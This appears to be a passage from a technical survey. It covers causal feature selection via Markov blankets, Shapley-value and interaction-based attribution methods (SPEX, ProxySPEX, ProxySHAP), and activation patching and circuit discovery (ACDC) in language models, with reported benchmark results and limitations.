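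The method assumes that each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise. It first discards variables that seem unrelated to the target's blanket, then retrains on the rest. This helps because A has d² entries, or 400 million for 20,000 genes, and standard ways of computing the exponential take time proportional to d³. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier algorithms on synthetic and real data and claims "excellent robustness in high-dimensional and complex data".

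"High-dimensional" has no fixed meaning in this literature, as the next method illustrates. Nguyen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning*, search for the set S that minimises the conditional entropy

H(Y | S) = H(Y, S) − H(S),

which is the uncertainty about Y that remains once S is known. Under causal faithfulness and causal sufficiency, the Markov blanket is the smallest set that reaches the minimum. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the variable that lowers the entropy most. When several additions in a row bring too little, it starts removing the variables that it can spare at least cost. This is a grow-and-shrink search with thresholds in place of significance tests.

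Entropy is difficult to estimate when relations are not linear. Nguyen and colleagues use a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms the data into independent normal variables through a series of reversible steps. Each step stretches the data by a known factor, so one can calculate the probability density, and from it the entropy. During training they hide random subsets of the variables, so that a single network learns the densities of many subsets and can estimate H(Y | S) for any target without retraining during the search. The guarantee that the search finds the blanket assumes that the network can approximate these densities as closely as necessary.

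The largest test by Nguyen and colleagues had 5,000 variables and 5,000 samples. The greedy search scored an F1 of 0.996, compared with 0.90 for the best rival. Total conditioning, which has to hold 4,998 variables fixed with only 5,000 samples, scored 0.53. But the causal graph had few arrows, and the data were linear with normal noise, which let them replace the flow with an exact formula based on the covariances. The result therefore supports the greedy search when the entropy formula is correct, but it doesn't show how the flow scales.

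The experiments with the flow itself covered at most 107 variables. With 100 simulated variables, nonlinear relations and 5,000 samples, it scored 0.88, while the best competing method scored 0.68. On measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human cells, it scored 0.84, against 0.65 for the best competing method. On the 107-variable network, which describes plant genes, it scored 0.96, but two older algorithms scored 0.95, probably because the relations in that network are linear. So the evidence for what the conclusion calls "high-dimensional and nonlinear settings" comes from about a hundred variables. That is an advance over methods that fail on 30 variables, but still far short of 20,000 genes.

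A trained model can cover many more variables when the data are sequences of events. In *SEQ2CAUSE*, Hugo Math (2026) starts from an autoregressive model, which predicts each event from those before it. To test whether an event causes an outcome, he compares the model's estimated probability of the outcome with and without the event, given the same history. Averaging the difference over many simulated histories gives the conditional mutual information, which an independence test would otherwise estimate from counts. Each history requires two queries to the model, and the same trained model handles every pair of event and outcome.

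Math applied this to vehicle error codes, using 50,000 sequences of about 150 codes each, with 29,100 types of code and 474 kinds of failure. IAMB and the other blanket algorithms he tried did not finish within three days. When he cut the problem down to 500 codes and 500 sequences, they finished but identified no causes correctly, because most combinations of a code and a failure were too rare to test. His own method found 48 per cent of the causes on a list that experts had drawn up, and 69 per cent of its selections were on the list, giving an F1 of 0.57. A simple measure of association had an F1 of 0.26. The experts' list was incomplete for some failures, so some selections counted as false may be real causes.

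Besides a good model, the method requires that causes precede effects, that there are no hidden common causes, and that every real link is strong enough to exceed a threshold. It also assumes that outcomes don't cause later events or one another. An outcome's Markov blanket then contains only its direct causes, so this assumption removes the cough problem. The assumption is plausible for a failure that ends the record, but not in a hospital, where a diagnosis changes which treatments and tests follow.

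Math also proves that the error in the estimated information shrinks as the model's predictions approach the true probabilities. It measures the gap by the excess cross-entropy ε, which is the model's prediction loss minus the lowest possible loss. But the proof's worst-case bound on the error is too loose to explain the results. At ε = 0.05, the value in the main simulations, the bound allows an error of about 1.6 bits, although information about a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed one bit. The experiment on single sequences used a threshold of less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to count a link as real. Math points out that the error for a particular target can be much smaller than ε. But users can't calculate ε on real data, because the lowest possible loss is unknown.

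Small errors also add up when the method combines many sequences. In a simulation with 1,000 event types and 50,000 sequences, 96 per cent of the links it reported were false. Math then added a correction that raises the threshold for each pair according to the likely model error. With the correction, 82 per cent of the reported links were real, but the method found only 55 per cent of all the real links.

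### Weakening causal faithfulness

All these methods can still miss a cause that looks irrelevant until we hold the right variables fixed. The odd-number relation among three coins is an extreme case. Lee and colleagues replace causal faithfulness with a weaker condition for such cases. If the variables selected so far do not separate X from Y in the graph, there must be some set Z of at most k variables such that X and Y are dependent given Z, whichever of the selected variables we also hold fixed. With k = 0, X and Y must be dependent without holding any extra variables fixed. With k = 2, the condition covers the three coins, because one coin becomes informative once we know the other two. The earlier example of exercise, appetite and weight needs only k = 1, even if the two effects cancel exactly.

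To keep the tests small, they also assume that if any set of selected variables can make X and Y independent, then a set of at most l variables can. They checked this assumption on their four benchmark networks. The average set had 2.2 variables or fewer in each network, but the largest had nine, and in the Barley network a limit of three would miss about one pair in six.

With K as the largest number of variables selected at any time and N as the number of samples, the worst-case cost is of the order of

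n^(k+1) × K^(k+l+1) × N

For n = 20,000 genes, the first factor is 20,000 for k = 0, 400 million for k = 1 and 8 trillion for k = 2. The largest network tested was Barley, with 48 variables. With k = 1, the algorithm did better there than HITON-MB, but with k = 3 it reached the 30-minute limit and scored zero. The relaxation therefore solves a different problem from the other methods: it finds causes that they miss, in data sets small enough for ordinary algorithms. It still assumes that there are no hidden variables.

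The following table compares the largest tests of methods with reported F1 scores. The scores come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Largest test | Samples | F1 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy search with exact formula (Nguyen and colleagues) | 5,000 simulated variables, linear | 5,000 | 0.996 | one evaluation per candidate and round |
| Entropy search with flow (Nguyen and colleagues) | 107 variables | 5,000 | 0.96 | training one network, then as above |
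| Sequence model (Math) | 29,100 event types | 50,000 sequences | 0.57 | training one network, then two queries per event and history |
| k-order search with k = 1 (Lee and colleagues) | 48 variables | 5,000 | 0.52 | grows with the square of the number of variables |

### Do causal selections predict better?

Two common reasons for recovering a causal graph are to make better predictions and to transfer better to new settings. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested both on 16 prediction tasks with real tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. They chose the causal variables themselves from knowledge of the subject, so the comparison did not depend on a search algorithm, although their choices could be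 wrong.

In all 16 tasks, models with all available variables were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models did not lose less accuracy in the new domain. Methods designed to learn predictors that transfer did no better than ordinary models trained on the same causal variables. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose variables that performed no better than the hand-picked ones. The conclusions held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for misclassified variables.

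This can be true even if predictions from causes remain valid when circumstances change, as the smoking example shows. A model that uses only smoking classifies 82 per cent of patients correctly, and a model that uses the whole Markov blanket classifies 86 per cent correctly. If every patient takes a medicine that completely suppresses coughing, the blanket model's accuracy falls to 63 per cent, while the smoking model's stays at 82 per cent. But the smoking model is more accurate only when more than about 18 per cent of patients take the medicine. Below that share, the additional information from the cough improves the blanket model's accuracy more than the medicine reduces it.

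Even the smoking model can fail when the population changes, because the small example leaves out a genetic cause of lung cancer that is in the full LUCAS graph. If the gene variant is more common in another region, the disease rates among smokers and non-smokers will be different there. Real data sets rarely record every cause, which may be why the causal models in the 16 tasks lost as much accuracy as the others. Nastl and Hardt's result makes causal selection a poor default for moving a model between ordinary populations, though it does not rule out an advantage under drastic interventions.

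Their causal models left out effects of the outcome, which the Markov blanket includes. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the blanket itself in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*. They generated 3,450 artificial data sets, each with 1,000 samples and 40 to 1,000 candidate variables, and trained six kinds of regression model. Training and test data came from the same population, so they tested accuracy but not transfer to other populations.

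They first gave each model the true blanket, taken from the graph that generated the data. The median reduction in prediction error, relative to using all variables, depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Median reduction in error with the true blanket |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients but keeps every variable | 35% |
| Small neural network | 24% |
| TabICL, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables | 18% |
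| TabPFN, another such transformer | 12% |
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 4% |
| Lasso | 2% |

The lasso and XGBoost gain little because they already ignore many variables. For the others, the benefit is small below 200 variables and grows as the table gets wider. The reason is easiest to see for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed variables. If the p variables in use include the whole blanket, the expected squared error exceeds its minimum by

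σ² p / (n − p − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the excess is 2 per cent of the noise variance for a blanket of 20 variables, 25 per cent for 200 variables and about 400 per cent for 800. The extra variables carry no additional information, but the regression has to estimate a coefficient for each of them.

In practice, researchers must first estimate the Markov blanket from data, and most of the benefit disappeared when Wan and colleagues did this. They tried Grow-Shrink, HITON-MB and GES, an algorithm that searches for the best-scoring whole graph. GES completed only 9 per cent of the tasks with 80 variables and none with 100. Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB stopped at 200 variables, where they reached F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.59. Wan and colleagues attribute this limit to the growing number of tests. But both algorithms finished nearly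 all the 200-variable tasks, in about eight seconds on average, so the published times do not show how they would have performed at 1,000.

At 200 variables, ridge regression predicted better with Grow-Shrink's selection than with all variables on 99 per cent of the tasks, but TabPFN did so on only 37 per cent. HITON-MB's selections improved TabPFN's predictions on at most 5 per cent of the tasks at any size. Most of the variables HITON-MB chose were in the Markov blanket, but it missed more than half of the blanket's members.

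Omitting a member of the Markov blanket does more harm than including a superfluous variable. Each superfluous variable adds about σ²/n to the prediction error, which shrinks as data accumulate, whereas more samples cannot recover the information in a missing variable. Wan and colleagues estimated that TabPFN predicts better from a selection than from the full table only if the selection contains at least about 80 per cent of the blanket. Leaving out only the children's other parents, such as allergy, already harmed predictions. F1 counts both kinds of error equally, so a higher F1 score need not mean better predictions.

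The experiments used only artificial data and regression tasks. Within those limits, the results suggest that selection should help only when the data have many variables and few samples, the model is bad at ignoring irrelevant variables, and the selection includes nearly all the relevant ones. A lasso meets much of the same need without any causal search.

### When accuracy is not the aim

Defenders of causal selection can reply that a doctor who wants to prevent lung disease needs to know about smoking, however well stained fingers predict the disease. They are right when the selected features are direct causes. Comparing predictive accuracy cannot show how much the disease rate would fall if nobody smoked. Nastl and Hardt did not measure the effects of interventions, so their experiments are not evidence against using causes to plan prevention.

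The reply does not work for Markov blankets, because a correct blanket loses no information about the target. If a model predicts much worse with the selected set than with the full table, in the same population and with plenty of data, that is a sign that the set has missed something. Poor accuracy is then evidence that the explanation is wrong. This applies to HITON-MB's selections, which the true graphs show were incomplete.

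Even a perfect Markov blanket can include variables that don't affect the outcome, so it can't be used as a list of things to change. Most of the methods in this section return effects, such as cough, along with causes, such as smoking, and leave the user to tell them apart. Orthogonal search, DRCFS and Math's method return only direct causes, but they rely on the user to guarantee that no candidate is an effect of the outcome. If that guarantee is wrong, checking predictive accuracy will not reveal the mistake, because including an effect usually improves the predictions.

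A list of causes therefore needs a separate test, ideally an experiment that changes the selected variables and measures the outcome. Simulations can substitute for experiments because their true graph is known. The selections for the vehicle failures were scored against engineers' judgement, so the score of 0.57 measures agreement with experts, not how many failures a manufacturer would prevent by eliminating the faults behind the selected codes.

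## How can the inputs that matter be found with few queries to the model?

Researchers can experiment freely on a trained model, so the main limit is the computation needed to run it. Changing one input at a time takes only one run per input, but it misses inputs whose effects depend on others. For example, if either of two words is enough to make a film review positive, deleting one of them changes nothing. Testing every combination would catch such cases, but n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, which is too many to test when n is large.

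### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and underlies SHAP, condenses all these combinations into one number per input. It starts from a value function v(S), the model's output when the inputs in S keep their values and the others are absent. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)],

where the sum runs over every set T of other inputs and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets with the same size as T. An equivalent procedure is to add the inputs in random order, note how much the output changes when i enters, and average over all orders.

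The hospital's model from the smoking example can use smoking, stained fingers and cough as inputs. For a patient with all three, inputs left out of a subset are set to "no". The model doesn't use smoking, so the eight subsets produce only four different outputs: 14 per cent with neither stains nor cough, 52 with stains alone, 67 with cough alone and 93 with both. Stains add 38 points without cough and 26 with it. The two cases have equal weight, so the Shapley value of stains is their average, 32. Cough gets 47, the average of 53 and 41, and smoking gets zero. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with all the inputs and the output with none, which here is 79 points.

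Testing every subset of three inputs takes eight model runs, but 20 inputs take about a million and 1,000 would take about 10³⁰¹. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) ran every subset only for problems with at most 25 inputs, the largest of which have 33.6 million subsets. For larger problems, researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets or orders.

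### What should replace an absent input?

Treating an absent input as a "no" is arbitrary, because a patient without a cough is different from a patient who hasn't been checked for one. The usual alternative is to average the model's output over several possible values of the absent input, but researchers disagree about where those values should come from.

In a hypothetical clinic, half of the patients smoke, and 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have stained fingers. The clinic's model uses only the stains. It outputs 80 per cent for patients with stains and 40 per cent for the others, so its average output is 60 per cent. For a smoker with stained fingers, the Shapley values of smoking and stains must add up to 20 points, the difference between the model's output and its average.

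Janzing and colleagues draw absent inputs independently of the ones that are present. Fixing smoking at "yes" and drawing the stains from the whole clinic leaves the average output at 60, so smoking gets 0 points and stains get all 20.

The conditional approach draws the stains only from patients who also smoke, so the average output is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76. Smoking adds 16 points if it enters before stains and nothing if it enters after them. Averaging over the two orders gives smoking 8 points and stains 12.

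*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes using a causal graph of the inputs, so that fixing an input changes its effects but not its causes. Smoking causes stains, so the result is again 8 and 12. The conditional and causal approaches differ for a second model that uses only smoking and outputs 80 per cent for smokers and 40 for non-smokers. The conditional approach gives stains 8 points because they are evidence of smoking, while the causal approach gives them none because staining someone's fingers doesn't make them a smoker.

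| How to fill in absent inputs | Model that uses only stains | Model that uses only smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the others | smoking 0, stains 20 | smoking 20, stains 0 |
| Conditionally on the others | smoking 8, stains 12 | smoking 12, stains 8 |
| By the causal graph | smoking 8, stains 12 | smoking 20, stains 0 |

An auditor who wants to know which entries the program responds to needs independent replacement. Conditional values describe how much each fact would help someone predict the output without seeing the other facts. Causal values describe how the output would respond if the patient's life changed, including any knock-on effects. They can separate direct effects from indirect ones. In the first model, smoking's 8 points are entirely indirect, because smoking affects the output only through stains. But causal values require a correct causal graph, which is hard to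 obtain for thousands of inputs.

The original theory behind SHAP used conditional averages, which parts of the software approximated by independent replacement. Other researchers then tried to make the approximation more accurate. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake because they think independent replacement is the right method and should not be treated as an approximation to conditional averages. The clinic example supports them when the goal is to find the inputs that a model uses, even though independent replacement creates some unlikely patients.

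Text usually comes with no causal graph of its words and no obvious way to draw replacements for them. The methods in the rest of this section mostly mask a word by replacing it with a fixed placeholder, so their results describe how the model responds to texts with gaps.

### Testing many inputs at once

If only a few inputs matter, pooled tests, which mask many inputs at once, can find them with far fewer runs than testing each input separately. For example, five words in a 1,024-word text might affect the output. If masking the first 512 words together changes the output, at least one of the five is among them. Otherwise, all five are in the other half. Halving the group ten times narrows 1,024 words down to one. Repeating the search for each of the five words takes about 50 tests, plus a few to check whether any remain, instead of 1,024.

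No method that uses yes-or-no tests could do much better, because there are about 9.3 × 10¹² ways to choose 5 words from 1,024, and distinguishing them takes at least 44 such tests.

Halving works only if masking any group that contains an influential word visibly changes the output. If one word raises the output by a point and another in the same half lowers it by a point, masking that half leaves the output unchanged, and the search discards both. It also discards a word when another word outside the masked half can stand in for it. A more reliable scheme has to test each word with many different combinations of the other words masked and use the size of each change in the output.

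### SPEX: recovering interactions from coded masks

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) develops such a scheme for language models. It looks for interactions, which are the effects that inputs have together beyond their separate effects. In the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words individually give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise comes from the two words together.

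SPEX writes the value function as a sum with one term for every set T of inputs:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

This is a Fourier representation. The coefficient F(T) is added when S contains an even number of T's members and subtracted when it contains an odd number. For the hospital's model, with absent inputs set to "no", the coefficients are 56.5 for the empty set, −16 for stains, −23.5 for cough and −3 for the pair. Adding or subtracting them by this rule gives the model's four outputs. For example, when S contains both stains and cough, the output is 56.5 + 16 + 23.5 − 3 = 93. All four sets that include smoking have a coefficient of zero.

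The Shapley values follow from these coefficients without running the model again. In this example, they are −2 times the single-input coefficients, or 32 and 47. The pair's coefficient times four is −12, so stains and cough together raise the output by 12 points less than the sum of their separate effects.

A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients. SPEX assumes that only a few are large (sparsity) and that these belong to small sets of words (low order). It then searches for them as follows:

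1. Connect each word at random to some of eight switches, and keep a word only when an odd number of its switches are on. The 256 switch settings give 256 masks.
2. Run the model on all of them and combine the outputs into 256 sums. Each coefficient enters exactly one sum, so if few are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. To find out which set of words a large coefficient belongs to, repeat the masks with certain words flipped from kept to masked or back. The coefficient changes sign when the flip covers an odd number of the set's members.
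4. Do the same with two other random wirings of the switches. When one wiring reveals a coefficient, subtract it from the sums of the others, which may expose another coefficient there.

Flipping one word at a time would identify the set but take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead needs about 5 log₂ n flips, which it chooses with a BCH code, an error-correcting code for digital messages. In the standard setting, the basic decoder is guaranteed to work if the number of wrong signs plus the number of words in the set is at most five. For a set of three words, the guarantee therefore allows up to two wrong signs.

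For inputs of 974 to 1,992 words, using three wirings, 256 masks per wiring and 56 versions of each mask takes 43,008 runs. SPEX needs 21,504 runs for inputs of 12 to 36 words, so running every possible mask takes fewer runs for inputs of up to 14 words.

Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the recovered coefficients predict. They computed it on 10,000 new random masks for each text. They used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for the film reviews and a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters for the two question-answering tasks.

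| Task | Length of input | Approximate runs | R² of SPEX | Best R² without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 28,000–31,000 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions that require counting, adding or sorting (DROP) | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
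| Questions about several articles (HotpotQA) | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX found interactions at input lengths where listing them all was impractical. Its advantage was smaller on shorter inputs. For HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences, a method that lists every pair scored 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX.

However, random masks remove about half of the words. In a 1,000-word text, they nearly always keep between 450 and 550 words, so R² gives little information about how the model would respond to the intact text with one word changed.

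Editing natural text can test an explanation directly. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer about 92 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report that replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words almost eliminated the errors. This supports SPEX's explanation over SHAP's. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether all four words were necessary.

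### ProxySPEX: fewer runs through hierarchy

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by assuming a hierarchy, in which an important interaction usually has important subsets. If "never", "fails" and "impress" matter jointly, some of the pairs and single words should matter too.

To check this assumption, they ran SPEX on 20 examples each from film reviews and image captions until R² exceeded 0.9. For each large coefficient, they removed one member of its set at a time and counted how often the smaller set also had a large coefficient. On average, more than 80 per cent of the smaller sets did. The check could include only interactions that SPEX had found, but these accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation.

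ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains an ensemble of decision trees, called the proxy, to predict the outputs. A decision tree splits the masked inputs by whether one word is present, then splits each group by another word, so it builds larger interactions from smaller ones. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An exact formula converts the trees into Fourier coefficients. The largest 200 or so were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

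On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. The total time fell less, by a factor of three for the reviews and five for the captions. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks in their main comparison, or 9,216 to 36,864 for a 512-word text. Across their four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15 to 25 per cent higher than that of a lasso without interactions.

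They also used the coefficients to search, with an optimisation program, for the words whose joint removal should change the output most, then tested the choice by running the real model without those words. These removals changed the output over 20 per cent more than removals chosen by the lasso. This search is easier than finding the smallest set of inputs that is sufficient for the output, and it relies on the proxy being accurate.

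The same method works for anything that a researcher can include or leave out, such as the internal components of a model. In the largest application, the inputs were an image classifier's 50,000 training images, and each run retrained the classifier on half of them. Earlier researchers had published the results of 300,000 such runs. ProxySPEX found groups of near-duplicate images and pairs from different classes that jointly influenced a prediction, but the published examples don't show how accurate the whole approximation was.

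### Correcting the proxy's errors

The coefficients from ProxySPEX describe the trees, which may differ from the model. Extracting them also takes time that grows as 4ᵈ with the depth d of a tree, so deep trees are impractical. ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, addresses both problems. It calculates Shapley values and interactions directly from the leaves of the trees, in time proportional to the size of the tree. It can then add a correction:

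interaction in the model = interaction in the proxy + interaction in (model − proxy)

The last term comes from the proxy's errors on the masks that the model has already seen, so it needs no new runs.

This correction reliably improves Shapley values for single inputs, but it can make estimates of interactions worse. For interactions among k ≥ 2 of n inputs, the bound on its variance is proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. With 1,000 inputs, keeping that bound small takes far more than 1,000 runs for pairs and far more than a million for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. When they explained how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, combined 60 to 72 words and image patches, the correction took about ten times as long and brought no improvement.

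Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude, and it could handle more than 1,000 inputs without the correction. With more than 25 inputs, however, Thies and colleagues could measure errors only on problems where the right answer could be calculated independently. Many of these problems used models made of decision trees, which a tree-based proxy can imitate easily. The researchers acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP's advantage also held for other kinds of model, including vision and language transformers.

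### When few small interactions are not enough

The decision trees in ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP work poorly when an interaction has no important subsets. In the earlier example of three coins, the outcome depends on whether the number of heads is odd. Splitting on any single coin doesn't improve a tree's predictions, so the tree has no basis for choosing its first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness with artificial functions made of ten random five-input interactions whose subsets had no effects of their own. SPEX doesn't require important interactions to have important subsets, and it can represent the three-coin relation with only one Fourier coefficient besides the constant.

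A rule that requires many words at once is harder for SPEX to find. Suppose a model refuses a request only if ten particular words all appear. The rule's Fourier representation has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coefficients of equal size, each about a thousandth of the total effect. A random mask keeps all ten words in one run in 1,024 on average, so 43,000 runs would contain about 42 refusals. An approximation that missed the rule entirely could still have a high R², because the rule affects only 0.1 per cent of the masked texts, even though the rule would determine the output for the intact text.

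The Möbius representation has one term for each set of inputs that must all be present, so it needs only one coefficient for this rule. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites a method that finds K such interactions in time proportional to nK log n. But Kang and colleagues say this method fails in practice because it amplifies noise. Calculating the coefficient for ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so independent errors in those outputs grow by a factor of √1,024 = 32.

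Evidence that real models have few important interactions comes mainly from short inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's outputs on all possible masks. Three per cent is about 31 interactions for ten inputs but about 31,000 for twenty. If the share stayed constant, the number of important interactions would double with every added input, and no method that relies on sparsity would scale.

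For the longest film reviews, SPEX kept an average of only 82 coefficients, fewer than the number of words, but these left 29 per cent of the variation unexplained. The unexplained part may come from many weak interactions, or from a few large ones that the decoder could not identify.

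## What does it cost to test every internal component?

The masking experiments of the previous section also work inside a model, where a researcher overwrites a component's activation instead of hiding a word. The simplest search tests every component, or every connection between components, separately. This takes thousands of model runs per behaviour for GPT-2 small, which is feasible, but it can take billions for learned features. Even testing every component separately misses components that can replace one another.

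### Copying an activation between two prompts

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts that differ in one word, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations from the Louvre run. They then run the Colosseum prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the saved value, let the change affect all later components, and measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

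The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities, so here the measure is m = logit(Rome) − logit(Paris). If x is the Colosseum prompt, x′ is the Louvre prompt and a_c is the activation of component c, then

effect of c = m(x) − m(x | do(a_c = a_c(x′)))

Suppose m is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −5 on the Louvre prompt. If copying one attention head's activation lowers m from 4 to 1, the head's effect is 3, a third of the gap between the prompts.

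Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits to probabilities because components add directly to logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that merely damages the model also brings the two logits being compared closer together, so they also recommend checking each logit separately.

The second prompt determines which components the test can find. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates components that track the language, and patching from the Louvre prompt locates those that track the landmark. A component that only signals that a place name should come next has about the same activation on both landmark prompts, so patching it from one to the other has little or no effect, even if the model's output depends on it.

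### ACDC, an automated search for circuits

Researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that produces the behaviour, because a list of important components does not show how they work together. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates this search.

Each component of a transformer adds its output to a token's list of numbers, and later components read the running total. To cut one connection, ACDC changes what a single later component reads. It subtracts the earlier component's contribution on the original prompt and adds the contribution from the other prompt. All other components still read the original value. The search then goes as follows:

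1. Start with every connection in place and choose a threshold τ.
2. Begin at the output and cut one of the connections that lead into it.
3. Compare the new predictions with the full model's. If the cut increases the difference by less than τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the other connections into the output, then for the earlier components that still have a route to it.

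ACDC measures the difference between two sets of predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)],

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the full model and the reduced one give to token t. It is zero only if the two agree completely. The threshold limits the damage from each cut but not the total. With τ = 0.05, a hundred cuts that each add 0.01 would all pass and together raise the divergence by 1.

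The same divergence yields a score for circuit faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest is switched off or replaced. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses the normalised form

circuit faithfulness = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(empty circuit)

A perfect match scores 1, and a model with every connection cut scores 0. If cutting everything gives a divergence of 4 and the circuit alone gives 0.4, the score is 0.9.

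Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections included all five component types in the known circuit. The hand-made circuit has 262 connections, so ACDC found only about a quarter of it. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably contain superfluous connections and miss important ones, so neither count is a reliable standard.

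For the sentences about John and Mary, ACDC took eight minutes on one graphics processor and found nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the documented circuit. It missed the heads that make the correct name less likely. With a much lower threshold it found some of these, but it also kept many heads that the earlier study had not reported.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) compares ACDC to constraint-based causal discovery methods, such as the PC algorithm. Both start with a dense graph and delete connections that fail a test. ACDC has two advantages. It intervenes instead of testing for independence in a fixed sample, and the direction of each connection is already known because a transformer computes its layers in order. But ACDC is greedy, like the shrink phase of IAMB, and never reconsiders a deleted connection. On one task,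 its result depended on the order in which it tested the connections.

### Zero, average and swapped values

ACDC normally swaps in values from another prompt, but researchers have also removed components by setting their activations to zero or to their average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly better justified than zero, which has no special meaning for most activations. They recommend swapping over both because swapping isolates one difference between two prompts.

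Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with zeros and with swapped values. They scored how well it separated the connections of known circuits from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is the level of random guessing:

| Task | Swapped values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary sentences | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Larger number | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Completing documentation of Python code | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Computing proportions, in a tiny compiled transformer | 0.68 | 1.00 |
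| Reversing a list, in a tiny compiled transformer | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Swapping in activations from a second prompt did better on the three language tasks, but replacing activations with zeros recovered the compiled transformers' circuits perfectly. The compiled results deserve particular weight because a program generated those transformers, so their true circuits are known. Swapping cannot detect a component whose activation is the same on both prompts, so Conmy and colleagues had to scramble the word-position information in the second prompt when testing the compiled transformers. Without this change, ACDC missed every component that depended on position alone.

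The choice of replacement value also affects comparisons between search methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite earlier work in which changing this value reversed the methods' ranking by circuit faithfulness.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three replacements on one scale. ("Ablation" is the general term for removing a component.) If an activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on its partner, a replacement value v has the dose

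λ = 2 (m̄ − v) / (a′ − a), with m̄ = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 is a full swap. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, so that a dose of 0 sets it to 5. Setting it to zero is a dose of −5, and replacing it with its average over general text, say 1, is a dose of −4. Both are far outside the range from −1 to 1 between the two natural values. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded almost linearly within this range but levelled off beyond −1, so an effect measured by setting a neuron to zero may be a poor guide to what the neuron does in ordinary use.

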